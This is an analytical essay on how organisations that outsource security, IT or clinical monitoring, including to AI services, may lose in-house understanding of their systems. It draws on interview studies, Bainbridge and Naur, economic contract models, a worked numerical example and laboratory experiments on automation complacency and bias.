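# Outsourced monitoring and the loss of in-house understanding of one's own systems

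## What a client hands over, and what it may lose

In outsourced monitoring, an organisation (the client) pays someone else to watch its computer networks, IT systems or patients for signs of trouble. The monitor is whoever or whatever does the watching, whether a provider's staff, a hospital alert system or, increasingly, an AI service. The practice is common, partly because few organisations can afford to keep specialists on duty all night. But a client that stops watching its own system may gradually stop understanding it, and may then miss failures it would once have caught, including failures of the monitor.

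### One alert in each setting

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's networks and devices for attacks and responds to them. *Building a Security Operations Centre (SOC)*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a SOC's role as limiting the damage from attacks that get past the preventive defences. SOCs work from logs, the records that computers keep of events such as logins and file transfers. *To SOC or not to SOC*, a 2023 NCSC blog post by David S, describes the usual process. A security information and event management (SIEM) tool takes in the logs, correlates them, checks them against rules and issues alerts. Analysts then triage the alerts, sorting the real and urgent ones from the rest.

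For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 SOC staff from 17 organisations. One interviewee mentioned an alert called the "impossible traveler". Suppose an employee's account logs in from Frankfurt at 9:00 and from Singapore at 9:40. A rule compares the distance with the time and raises the alert. An analyst then checks things the rule doesn't cover, such as whether the employee uses a service that routes her traffic through another country, and decides whether to close the alert or lock the account.

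A managed security service provider (MSSP) does some or all of this work for clients under contract. The same alert now reaches an analyst who watches many companies at once and has probably never heard of the employee. For the master's thesis *Outsourced incident management services* (2015), Reyes Zúñiga interviewed staff at seven MSSPs and one independent expert. One provider said that it escalates alerts by notifying the client by phone or other means, depending on severity. Another said that it sometimes presses the client to act or asks for permission to investigate further. The provider's analyst therefore decides whether the client hears about an alert, and someone at the client decides what to do about it. If the analyst wrongly dismisses the alert, the client may never learn that it existed.

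IT outsourcing can cover backups and infrastructure as well as security monitoring. *Mitigate Risks from Managed Service Providers in Cloud Environments* (2024), from the US security agencies NSA and CISA, defines managed service providers as businesses that deliver, operate or manage IT services under contract. Suppose the nightly backup of a client's payroll database fails. The provider's software opens a ticket, and a technician reads the error, frees some disk space and runs the job again. The technician also decides whether to tell the client that the disk is nearly full, so the provider is monitoring its own work. *The Case for Outsourcing Security*, a 2002 essay on Schneier on Security, warns that a firm in this position might fix a problem without telling the client, and advises clients to buy management and monitoring from different companies.

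Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians alerts, risk scores or highlighted findings. It commonly warns them about drugs that interact and about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Comparison of methods of alert acknowledgement by critical care clinicians* describes the sepsis alert system in an intensive care unit at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. When the algorithm detects severe sepsis, a yellow icon appears on the unit's patient-monitoring screens. A clinician then examines the patient and decides whether to treat. The icon turns green once staff have completed the four steps of a standard three-hour treatment bundle. Clinicians can also switch the icon on themselves when they suspect sepsis that the algorithm has missed, but this is only useful if somebody on the unit can still recognise sepsis without a prompt.

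Some newer systems predict a patient's future condition. Sepsis Watch, at Duke University Hospital, uses a deep learning model that its developers built from 42,000 hospital stays. According to *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, it uses the patient's record every hour to estimate the chance that the patient will meet the hospital's definition of sepsis within the next four hours. This prediction is harder for a doctor to check than a claim about the patient's present state, which can be checked at the bedside.

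### The four parts of in-house understanding

A client that outsources monitoring may lose knowledge of the system, skill at spotting failures, the ability to judge the monitor, and access to the data that the other three depend on.

Knowledge of the system covers what is connected to what, which parts matter most and what normal activity looks like. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from an American not-for-profit research organisation, lists this knowledge as its first strategy. A SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues that the team's AI model kept flagging the nightly backups as suspicious, because data theft can also look like large encrypted transfers at night. The staff knew the backup schedule, but the model had no information about it. A client can lose this kind of knowledge when it changes provider. One of the firms in Reyes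 Zúñiga's thesis said that an outgoing provider passes on what it is obliged to, but not other knowledge built up over years and sometimes never written down.

Skill at spotting failures is separate from knowledge of the system. Knowing the backup schedule is of little use to someone who cannot read the log where the transfer appears. An analyst who once read raw login records but has spent the past five years reading summaries of them may no longer recognise an intruder's slow, spaced-out password guesses.

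To judge the monitor, a client has to know what the monitor covers and whether it is working. *Cyber Onboarding is 'Broken'*, by Onwubiko and Ouazzane, points out that a SOC can watch only the systems connected to its platform. Even a connected system can stop sending logs without anyone noticing, a risk that David S raises. In both cases the client gets no alerts from the system, and a client that can no longer judge its monitor will take the lack of alerts as a sign of safety. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which brings together the US bank regulators, warned banks about this in guidance from the early 2010s. Its *Appendix D* lists a "false sense of security" among management as a risk of hiring an MSSP, and holds that effective oversight requires technical expertise inside the bank. Schneier's essay concedes that good and bad computer security are hard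 to tell apart, and recommends choosing a provider by reputation. That may be sensible for a buyer with no expertise, but a client can learn little from a provider's reputation about whether its own log feed has stopped.

Of the four, access to data depends most on the contract. NCSC's *Protecting Against Cyber Threats to Managed Service Providers and their Customers* (2022), written with agencies from four other countries, notes that months can pass before anyone detects an incident. It therefore advises organisations to keep their most important logs for at least six months. It also advises clients to ensure that the contract lets them see the provider's logging. Without such terms, a client that ends its contract in June may find in September that it has lost access to its old provider's logs, the only record of a break-in the previous spring.

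### Four conditions that look alike

Suppose an intruder copies a client's files for three weeks, and neither the monitor nor anyone at the client notices. Any of four conditions could explain why the client missed it, and the failure would look the same to an outsider in each case.

| Condition | Why nobody at the client noticed | What reverses it, and how fast |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | Staff had the skill, but had stopped checking a monitor that was usually right | A reason to look again; hours or days, though the old habit can return |
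| Skill erosion | Staff once had the skill and lost it through lack of use | Regular practice; probably weeks or months |
| Unformed skill | Staff never learned, because the monitor already did the work when they arrived | Full training, perhaps a year or more, and someone able to teach |
| Lost access | Staff had the skill but could not see the relevant data | Days if the data exist and the contract allows it; longer if the parties must renegotiate; never if the provider has deleted the data |

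The times are rough estimates based on the nature of each condition, not measurements. They suggest why the distinction matters in practice. Training does not help skilled staff who cannot see the logs, and reminders to stay alert do not help people who never learned what to look for.

The evidence that all four occur is uneven. On complacency, the SOC manager with the backup problem said that people skip one review because the tool has been working well, "and then they skip it again and again". A few of the staff Thurner and colleagues interviewed admitted that they did not always verify the output of AI tools. Skill erosion came up as a prediction. One analyst asked how many people can still read a conventional map, and expected SOCs to raise a generation that relies completely on AI. The prediction about a new generation describes unformed skill, since those people would never have learned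 to work without AI.

Reyes Zúñiga's thesis has more direct testimony on skills that clients never develop. One provider said a drawback of its own trade is that clients become dependent and do not build the capability themselves. The independent expert added that some providers are comfortable with clients who stay "essentially ignorant". The thesis includes no clients, so this testimony is second-hand, but the provider's admission is more credible because providers have little commercial reason to volunteer it. FFIEC combines two of the conditions when it lists the loss of a bank's "experience, knowledge, and skill development" as a single risk.

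One condition can also lead to another. Staff who check too little for long enough get no practice, and their skill presumably fades. If they would have trained the next recruits, the recruits may never acquire it. Some evidence points the other way. A security chief told Thurner and colleagues that an AI tool now trains and certifies new analysts at the company, and that onboarding is much faster as a result. This doesn't show whether those analysts could manage without the tool.

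### The comparison that matters

Many clients had little in-house security expertise to lose. MITRE gives small businesses, small colleges and local governments as typical of organisations with no formal SOC, where security is one duty among several. Such an organisation has no security team to lose when it hires an MSSP, though it may continue to lack security skills.

A client may also see more than it did before. Bruce Schneier's essay puts the minimum for round-the-clock cover at five full-time employees. A week has 168 hours, so filling one seat takes just over four people on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for illness and holidays. Schneier also argues that attacks on any one company are too rare to keep a good team engaged, whereas a provider deals with them daily and can use what it learns from one client to protect the rest. He had a stake in this as a founder of Counterpane, one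 of the monitoring firms the essay recommends. He still seems right about the value of practice, which complicates the case against outsourcing, because an in-house team that rarely meets an attack may lose its skills too.

Some of Reyes Zúñiga's interviews also support this view. One provider described companies that own detection tools but do not look at the logs, and the independent expert said that outsiders discover a large share of breaches before the victim does. Outsourcing should be judged against what such a client would have noticed alone, which may be close to nothing. A bank that disbands an experienced team has much more to lose.

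### When the monitor is software

AI services change who, or what, handles security signals before they reach the client. In the simplest case, the client's own analysts use a vendor's AI tool. It is also common for the provider's analysts to use one, and the client may know little about it. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees told Thurner and colleagues that the company uses an AI application to triage the "impossible traveler" alert. An engineer at an MSSP reported that AI now writes text for the incident reports sent to clients. A client who reads such a report is judging a provider that itself relies on a vendor. One engineer, asked about bias in the model, felt unable to do anything about it because the training data were a matter for the vendor.

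Concern has also shifted from false alarms, a long-standing complaint among SOC staff, to missed attacks. False alarms waste time, but staff can see them. The backup alerts were false alarms, and people who knew the system could dismiss them. A missed attack produces no alert for them to check. The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026, and interviewees' complaints about generic or shallow output may have quickly become outdated as models improved. Thurner and colleagues expect organisational problems, such as a SOC's inability to supply the right data, to last longer.

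Hospitals face a similar question about who checks the software. US law excludes some decision support software from the definition of a medical device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software the agency considers excluded. Hospitals have to do more of the checking themselves when they use excluded software.

### What a direct test would need

To find out whether delegation weakens a client, a researcher would have to measure the client's unaided detection: the share of failures that its own staff notice without the monitor's help. The measurement would have to take place before delegation and again some years after, and at similar clients that kept the work in-house. Write A₀ and A₁ for the delegating clients' scores before and after, and B₀ and B₁ for the others. The effect of delegation is then

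(A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀).

Suppose clients who delegate monitoring and clients who don't both start by finding 12 of 20 planted failures. Later, the delegating clients find 7 and the others find 11. The effect of delegation is (7 − 12) − (11 − 12) = −4, or four fewer failures found out of 20. Without the second group, the researcher would have attributed the full drop of five to delegation.

Planting the failures is feasible because SOCs already use red teams, specialists who imitate attackers to test detection. Some of the planted failures should affect the monitor itself. For example, the researcher could cut one of its log feeds and time how long the client takes to notice. Follow-up rounds could separate the four conditions. If staff find the failure as soon as they are told it exists, complacency is the likely explanation. If they find it only after receiving the full logs, they had lost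 access. If they still can't find it, they lack the skill, and each person's earlier score shows whether they ever had it.

Choosing the comparison group is harder. Companies often hire an MSSP because they lack expertise or have just had a breach, so they may already have been weaker than companies that don't hire one, or changing in different ways. Random assignment would solve this, but few companies would let a researcher decide who monitors their network.

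No published study appears to have carried out the whole design. In medicine, *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) still listed the effect of these systems on the clinicians who use them as unknown. A later study of colonoscopies compared doctors' unaided detection before and after AI was introduced, but it had no comparison group without AI. Security may in one respect be easier to study than medicine, because staff can search a recorded month of logs for planted attacks while the monitor continues to guard the live network.

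## Theories of why delegation would weaken the client

No one has directly tested whether delegation weakens the client, so the expectation that it does rests largely on theory, most of it from other fields. Psychologists developed this theory by studying automated plants and cockpits, and organisation researchers by studying programming teams and industrial laboratories. Only the economic models deal with security outsourcing, and they raise the possibility that even a client that fully understands its position may choose to let its own detection lapse.

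### The operator who only watches

By the early 1980s computers were taking over routine control in process industries such as chemicals. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, mostly checking that the automatic system works and taking over when it doesn't.

Taking over control of a process requires skill. An experienced operator can move the process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Physical skills fade without use, so operators who have only watched for years may be novices again. When the readings swing after they make an adjustment, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their own correction was clumsy. They also take over only when something has already gone wrong, which is when the job needs more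 skill than usual.

Knowledge of the process fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often. Bainbridge added that such knowledge develops only through use, with feedback on whether it worked, so classroom teaching alone has little lasting effect. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would lack the experience needed to develop the same skills.

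Another kind of knowledge lasts only hours. An operator in control keeps a running picture of the plant, made up of predictions and decisions about what it will do next. Manual operators sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build it up. An operator who has to take over suddenly lacks this picture, which later researchers call being "out of the loop". A client that has outsourced its monitoring is out of the loop most of the time. If its provider phones at two in the morning about an intruder on a file server, the duty manager has to decide, without knowing what else has happened on the network that week, whether to shut the server down.

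Monitoring an automated system is no easier than taking over from it. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies which found that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and the operator has to notice if the alarm fails, but operators stop checking equipment that has worked well for a long time. Making them log the readings doesn't solve the problem, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in. A manager may likewise sign off a provider's monthly report without taking it in.

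It is hard for a person to check a machine that does the job better. The operator can't repeat the computer's calculations as fast as it makes them, so he can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the plant's owner installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear what standard the operator should use. Bainbridge called this kind of checking an impossible task. A client that hires a security provider for expertise it lacks has a similar problem when it tries to judge the provider's work.

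Automation can also hide a fault while it develops. Suppose a tank has a slowly growing leak and a controller keeps the level steady by opening the inlet valve a little further each day. The level looks normal until the valve is fully open, and then it drops. A provider's technician can similarly hide a growing shortage of disk space by clearing files every night so that a client's backup can run. The client sees successful backups until there is nothing left to clear and the backup fails.

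Bainbridge's paper is a short argument that draws on other people's studies, and parts of it fit outsourcing better than others. The operators she describes might have seconds or minutes to take over. A client usually has to take over monitoring only when a contract ends or a provider fails, and it may have weeks to prepare. The half-hour limit on attention applies to displays where little happens, whereas SOC analysts tend to complain of too many alerts. The limit is a better fit for a client employee who hears from the provider three times a year. Bainbridge's operators could at least practise by running the process themselves. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. A client's staff often can't practise this way because the provider holds the tools and data.

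*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) applies this line of work to people who oversee AI systems. In a handover, a person takes control when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence, which requires awareness of the current situation. In error detection, a person spots a bad output and decides whether to override it. This works only if the error is detectable, the person can detect it and an effective intervention exists. Gaube and colleagues warn that bad design can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so, which creates an illusion of control.

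The framework also allows for a client that no longer checks individual alerts. One person may correct single outputs as they appear while another looks for a decline in the system's performance over weeks. In a hospital, for example, a radiologist might correct a report while a safety officer tracks the software's accuracy. A client could give up the first kind of checking and keep the second, as long as it could still find out which cases the monitor got wrong.

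### Knowledge that stays with the people who do the work

The psychological account concerns the skills of individual staff, whom a client could in principle replace with new people and hand the documentation. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) gives a reason to doubt that this would work. He held that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how the program deals with some part of the world, and that the program text is secondary. He called this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense that a person who has a theory of something can do it, explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

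One of Naur's two cases concerned a company that sold a large system, of about 200,000 lines of code, for monitoring industrial production, and adapted each copy to the customer's sensors and displays. The company's fault-finders had worked on the system full time for several years, starting while it was still being designed. They diagnosed faults almost entirely from what they already knew and from the annotated code, and could think of no extra documentation that would help them. The programmers who ran the system at particular sites had the documentation and full guidance from the company, but they regularly got stuck on problems that the fault-finders solved easily.

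His other case was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. One group built it, and another set out to extend it with the first group's full documentation and advice. The original programmers saw at once that several of the second group's main proposals ignored features described at length in the documentation and would have spoiled the design. About ten years later, after other programmers had changed the compiler further without the first group's guidance, its original structure was still visible but no longer effective.

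According to Naur, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. The program may keep running and producing useful results, and its death becomes apparent only when someone asks for a change and nobody can give an intelligent answer. A client that dissolves its monitoring team could be in this state for years without noticing. Naur's remedy was for newcomers to work closely with people who already have the theory, and he considered it strictly impossible to rebuild the theory from documents alone. On this view, a client that changes provider and receives only handover notes would have to start again.

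Naur's two cases, both taken from his own experience or that of people he knew, are too few to justify the words "strictly impossible". AI systems can also now read a long program and answer questions about it, so documents can yield more than they could in 1985. But neither people nor software can recover what nobody wrote down, and much of what a client knows about its own network was never written down.

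Organisation theory adds that a company needs its own knowledge to use anyone else's. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) gave that name to a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and use it commercially. They argued that this ability depends mainly on what the firm already knows about related subjects. Their evidence included a psychology experiment in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than students who were new to programming. They also cited research which found that firms that do their own research and development make better use of outside findings.

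In-house research produces findings and the ability to understand other people's findings. Similarly, a client that monitors its own network gets both alerts and staff who can read a provider's alerts critically. When the client outsources the work, the provider replaces the alerts but not that ability. The accounts show the saving straight away but don't record the lost ability.

Cohen and Levinthal doubted that a firm could simply buy the ability back by hiring staff or consultants, because much of the necessary knowledge is specific to the firm and people acquire it only by working there. They were also sceptical about relying on a gatekeeper, an employee who follows outside developments and translates them for colleagues, because the colleagues need enough background to understand the translation. A client that keeps one capable person to deal with its provider may find that nobody else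 can act on what that person says.

The most troubling part of their account is what they called lockout. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field loses the absorptive capacity it needs to recognize signs of what it is missing, so it sees no reason to start investing again. Meanwhile, the cost of catching up rises. A case study of an accounting firm describes a similar cycle, in which reliance on software and loss of skill reinforced each other.

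Cohen and Levinthal were writing about innovation, however, and tested their ideas on R&D spending. Their model also implies that a firm needs little prior knowledge when outside information is simple and tailored to its needs. Almost anybody can act on a message that a particular laptop is infected and should come off the network, but the client needs much more knowledge to judge whether the provider has overlooked other infected laptops.

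### Effort that neither side can see

A client can see that its network is running, but not how many alerts the provider's analyst read. The provider may therefore be tempted to do less than it promised, since the client would bear the consequences, a problem economists call moral hazard.

In *A Game Theoretic Economics Framework to understanding the Information Security outsourcing Market*, Ding and Yurcik model a client and a provider who deal with each other over many periods. In each period the provider chooses how hard to work. The client sees only the benefit it gets from the service, which depends partly on luck, since a well-protected system may go down under heavy attack and a neglected one may run for a long time without trouble. If the client could see the provider's effort, a fixed fee would be best. Because it can't, the best contract makes payment depend on performance in each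 period and on the provider's record so far.

Ding and Yurcik assume that the client has data on the provider's past performance. That is doubtful when the client's staff no longer notice what the provider misses, because the record then contains little beyond what the provider chose to report. Outside checks only partly help. Chen and Anwar point out in *Fortress and Gatekeeper* (2026) that a certificate describes a supplier's controls at one moment, and that suppliers fill in their own security questionnaires. Their case is a break-in at Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used. Mixpanel learned on 9 November 2025 that an intruder had exported data, and it shared the affected dataset with OpenAI on 25 November. Mixpanel wasn't monitoring OpenAI's security, but the sixteen-day gap illustrates how a client may have to wait for a supplier to establish what happened.

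Ding and Yurcik also assume that the client always does its own part. Lee, Geng and Raghunathan (2013) drop this assumption in *Contracting Information Security in the Presence of Double Moral Hazard*. In their model, effort by either the client or the provider reduces the chance of a breach, but neither can see the other's effort, and each maximizes its own expected payoff. The usual contract gives the client a refund after a breach. If a breach costs $1 million and the provider must refund 70% of it, the client stands to lose $300,000 and the provider $700,000. Both would make the effort that is best overall only if each stood to lose the full $1 million. No refund rate achieves this, because a refund only divides the loss between them.

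Lee and colleagues show that adding a payment to an outsider after a breach doesn't solve the problem either. Under their solution, as Hui, Ke and colleagues (2019) explain in *Bilateral Liability-Based Contracts in Information Security Outsourcing*, the provider pays its other clients when one client suffers a breach. The provider loses money and the breached client receives no compensation, so both have good reason to work hard. Hui and colleagues looked at the contract terms of eight providers and found no arrangement of this sort. They propose that the provider cover the whole loss, but only if the client has met an agreed minimum of effort. Somebody has to verify that effort after the breach, and the attacker may have deleted the logs needed to do so.

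The refunds in their survey were often small, which also casts doubt on how much refunds explain in practice. For its security monitoring service, Dell SecureWorks offered one-thirtieth of the monthly charge, or $100 on a contract of $3,000 a month, and only to clients that had met its stated requirements. Such a client bears nearly all of its own losses, so the prospect of compensation is unlikely to make it relax. If it does relax, a more likely reason is that the provider already catches most failures and further checking seems to add little.

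A refund also depends on someone noticing the breach. Cezar, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2014), in *Outsourcing Information Security*, start from the fact that neither client nor provider can be sure of noticing one, because detection often takes specialised work. Clients commonly buy prevention and detection from the same provider. They find that this arrangement gives the provider a strong reason to neglect detection. Every breach the provider finds counts against its own prevention work.

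Cezar and colleagues find that giving prevention and detection to separate providers, much as Schneier on Security advised, reduces the neglect. But it creates new conflicts of interest between the client and the two providers, and it loses the advantage of having one company do two jobs that support each other. The outcome may be worse than with a single provider. They propose a third type of contract that improves on both arrangements in several respects.

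### A worked example

None of these contract models includes forgetting. A small calculation with hypothetical numbers shows what happens when a client responds sensibly to a good monitor, and what forgetting adds.

Suppose a monitor catches a share m of all failures. The client independently catches a share e, including the same share of the failures that the monitor misses. Each failure that both miss costs the client L, and the client's effort costs c·e²/2 per failure. The square means that detection gets harder as it improves: going from 40% to 50% costs nine times as much as going from zero to 10%. The client chooses e to minimise

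(1 − m)(1 − e)L + c·e²/2.

Setting the derivative with respect to e to zero gives −(1 − m)L + c·e = 0, so the best choice is

e* = (1 − m)L/c.

A client does less itself when it hires a better monitor. If L/c = 0.5 and there are 100 failures, a client working alone chooses e = 0.5 and catches 50 of them. When it hires a monitor with m = 0.9, its best choice falls to e = 0.05.

| Situation | Monitor's share m | Client's share e | Failures missed out of 100 |
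|---|---|---|---|
| Client alone | 0 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Monitor hired, client cuts its effort | 0.9 | 0.05 | 9.5 |
| Monitor hired, client keeps its effort | 0.9 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Monitor stops before the client adapts | 0 | 0.05 | 95 |

The client is far better off with the monitor than without it, even after cutting its own effort. The cut adds 4.5 missed failures while the monitor works, but 45 if the monitor stops working, because the client then misses 95 failures instead of the 50 it would have missed before the cut.

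How long this lasts depends on whether the client can raise its effort again immediately. In the formula it can, and it returns to e = 0.5 as soon as it learns that the monitor has stopped. If Bainbridge and Naur are right, the client has to rebuild skill and knowledge first. Suppose that takes a year of steady improvement, during which another 100 failures occur. The client's average share over the year is then 0.275, so it misses 72 or 73 of them.

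In this model, a far-sighted client would retain only a little more skill to prepare for such breakdowns. If the monitor is out of action 10% of the time, it catches 81% of failures, and the client's best level of retained skill rises from 0.05 to 0.095. Retaining much more than that makes sense only if failures during a breakdown are unusually costly, or if the client values being able to rebuild.

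The cut in effort also makes the monitor look better to the client, even though the monitor's performance has not changed. Suppose the client judges the monitor by comparing the failures it caught with the misses the client has found. The monitor's apparent catch rate is then m/(m + (1 − m)e). With m = 0.9, the monitor misses 10 failures in 100. A client with e = 0.5 finds five of them and calculates 90/95, or 94.7%. A client with e = 0.05 finds half a failure on average and calculates 90/90.5, or 99.4%. If the client believed the 99.4% figure, it would cut its effort again, to about 0.003.

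A deterioration in the monitor becomes hard to see for the same reason.

| True catch rate of the monitor | Apparent rate when e = 0.5 | Apparent rate when e = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94.7% | 99.4% |
| 50% | 66.7% | 95.2% |

Suppose a monitor that caught 90 of every 100 failures now catches only 50. A client that still finds half of the monitor's misses would see the monitor's share of known failures fall from 94.7% to 66.7%, and would notice. A client that finds only 5% of the misses would see a fall from 99.4% to 95.2%, which it might mistake for a bad month, while the number of failures that nobody catches rises from 9.5 to 47.5 in every 100. That client would need another way to estimate the failures nobody has found, such as planting some itself.

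Hiring the monitor has reduced misses so far, but it can increase them for a client that was already good at detection. If a miss costs $8,000 and c is $10,000, then L/c = 0.8, and the client alone catches 80 failures in 100 and misses 20. If it hires a monitor that catches only 37.5% of failures, the client's best choice of e falls to 0.5, and the two together miss 0.625 × 0.5 × 100, or about 31.

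The client has still made a sensible decision by its own accounts. Before it hired the monitor, misses cost it $160,000 and its own effort cost $320,000, a total of $480,000. Now misses cost $250,000 and effort costs $125,000, a total of $375,000. The client is therefore better off with the monitor at any fee below $105,000, despite 11 more misses. But if some of the harm falls on other people, such as customers whose data leak or patients who are treated late, they may lose more than the client saves.

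If a client catches 80% of failures unaided (L/c = 0.8), hiring a monitor that catches less than 75% leads to more misses than the client had alone, and misses peak when the monitor catches 37.5%. The effect cannot occur if L/c is 0.5 or less, so only clients who caught more than half of their failures unaided are at risk. These would include a bank with an experienced security team, but not a small business with no security staff.

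### When both parties miss the same failures

The calculation assumes, often wrongly, that the client is as likely to catch a failure the monitor missed as any other failure. Some failures are hard for anyone to catch, such as a break-in by someone who uses a stolen password during office hours and opens only the files that the password's owner normally opens.

Suppose that eight of the monitor's ten misses are of this kind, and that a client with e = 0.5 finds one of the other two. Together they miss nine failures, compared with five in the original example. The client's effort adds less, so the client loses less by cutting it while the monitor works. The client also estimates the monitor's catch rate less accurately, even though it has lost no skill. It finds only one miss, so it calculates a rate of 90/91, or 98.9%.

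In the extreme case, which Hui and colleagues, following earlier work, call "best shot" protection, only the stronger party's effort counts. The client then finds nothing that the monitor has missed, and it is efficient for the party that gets more protection for its money to do all the work. While the monitor is working, the client loses nothing by giving up its own checks, and the monitor appears perfect however many failures it misses. If the monitor stops, though, the client misses all 100 failures, half of which it would once have caught.

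The client's staff may also catch failures that the monitor misses. If they know when the backups run, or that the finance director never works on Sundays, they may recognize a failure that looks ordinary to an outsider. If the client's 50 catches happened to include all ten of the monitor's misses, the two together would miss nothing. A client deciding what to retain should therefore care less about its overall catch rate than about how many of the monitor's misses it catches. A second team with the same tools and training as the provider would add little.

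### The case for specialisation

Bainbridge's observations can also support the opposing theory. If people can't watch a quiet screen for much more than half an hour, a client that outsources overnight monitoring gives up work its staff were probably doing badly. The staff could use that time to learn their own system, which an outsider is worst placed to do. Delegation might then improve their knowledge of the system even as they became less skilled at reading logs, but only if managers reassign them rather than cut their posts.

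Outside specialists are also cheaper. According to figures from the 2000s in Ding and Yurcik, an employee to manage security devices cost between $8,000 and $16,000 a month, and round-the-clock cover could cost more than three times as much. Providers charged between $600 and $4,000. Some firm-level statistics link IT outsourcing to higher productivity, although a productive firm is not necessarily good at noticing failures.

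Providers also get more practice, as Schneier on Security argued. A type of attack that hits any one company once in ten years will hit a provider's 200 clients about 20 times a year, and the provider's analysts can then tell every client what to look for. An in-house team may lack such outside contact. Cohen and Levinthal cite evidence that project groups communicate less with outsiders the longer their members have worked together, and they warn that a group with its own specialised language can become closed to outside ideas. A client that keeps everything in-house may therefore lose understanding too.

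Clients learn from a provider only if it teaches them, however, and a provider can block an attack for all 200 clients without teaching them anything. It also has limited reason to help clients manage without it. In the worked example, teaching would lower c, the client's cost of effort. With a monitor that catches 90% of failures, c would have to fall to a tenth of its old value before the client again chose to catch half of all failures. Good teaching could make up for some of the lost effort, but probably not all of it.

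The strongest argument for specialisation may concern society more than the individual client. Rowe, in *Will Outsourcing IT Security Lead to a Higher Social Level of Security?*, notes that when one organisation outsources its security, the provider's other clients and everyone else who uses the internet may benefit. Organisations don't count these benefits when they compare costs. So each client could become worse at noticing failures on its own while the total number of successful attacks falls. However, Lee and colleagues find that such spillovers can make double moral hazard worse. Clients who share a provider are also exposed to the same failures. If the monitor in the worked example stopped, all 200 clients would lose it on the same day and then compete for the same few experts who could help them do without it.

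## What controlled experiments show

Bainbridge wrote that operators stop checking equipment that has worked well for a long time. Ten years later, in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) published what they described as the first empirical evidence that this harms performance. Experiments of this kind have an advantage over studies of real clients because the researchers plant the failures and can count the ones people miss.

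### Watching a monitor that usually works

Parasuraman and colleagues had 40 people operate a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants had to notice themselves. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

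After about 20 minutes, people with a constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose routine kept changing. When participants had nothing to do except monitor, they noticed failures very efficiently with either kind of routine. So they could monitor, but did it less well when other tasks competed for their attention. A client's employee who oversees a security provider usually has other work too. The sessions were too short to test Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching a quiet display.

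In outsourced monitoring, the client often receives work that someone else has already checked. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, recreated this in a laboratory. Their 42 participants, all students, spent about 90 minutes searching 320 pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. One group worked alone. The other group received boards on which a robot arm had apparently marked the defects already, and was told to catch anything it had missed. The researchers had scripted the marks to cover all 72 defects in the first three quarters of the session and omit five of the last 24.

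On average, people working alone found 4.23 of those five defects, and people working with the robot found 3.30. The pictures were blurred except inside a small window that participants moved with the mouse, so the software could record how much of each board they examined and for how long. The two groups seemed to work equally hard, since both uncovered about nine-tenths of each board, took similar time and rated their effort as high. Cymek and colleagues concluded that the people with the robot had probably looked at the missed defects without taking them in. A client that judged its reviewers by how many reports they opened or how long they spent on them would not have detected this problem.

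This evidence is modest. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test on the same statistic would give about 0.07. The researchers advertised the two conditions as separate studies, so students who signed up to work with a robot may have differed from the others. The researchers also expected people with the robot to search less of each board and spend less time on it, but neither happened.

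Even so, people missed far fewer defects with the robot than without it. People working alone missed about a fifth of all defects, or nearly five in every 24. In the last quarter, a person and the robot together missed an average of 1.7, assuming that people left the robot's correct marks in place. The pair would have missed only 0.77 if the person had searched as well as people working alone, so inattention more than doubled the pair's misses. The client in the earlier worked example was in much the same position after it hired a good monitor and cut its own effort.

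People can also become less careful when a human colleague checks before them. Cymek and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Cymek and Manzey (2022) in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first person made almost no errors, the second checked less and less often and missed more defects than people who did the whole check alone. This is relevant to clients whose provider still employs human analysts.

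Other experiments have found no such effect. Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020) had people pack cotton balls into gift bags alone, with another person or with a robot, and found no difference in output or error rates. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* cites earlier research in which people did not slacken when their partner was only moderately reliable, and sometimes worked harder when the partner was poor. If the same holds for outsourcing, a client is most likely to stop checking when its provider is very good.

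### Wrong advice and missing alerts

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output, or on the absence of an alert, despite available evidence to the contrary. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis from a computer makes an error of commission, and one who overlooks a tumour because the computer didn't flag it makes an error of omission.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured errors of commission among 27 radiologists, in a study that *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews in detail. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a finding looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence in the product, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

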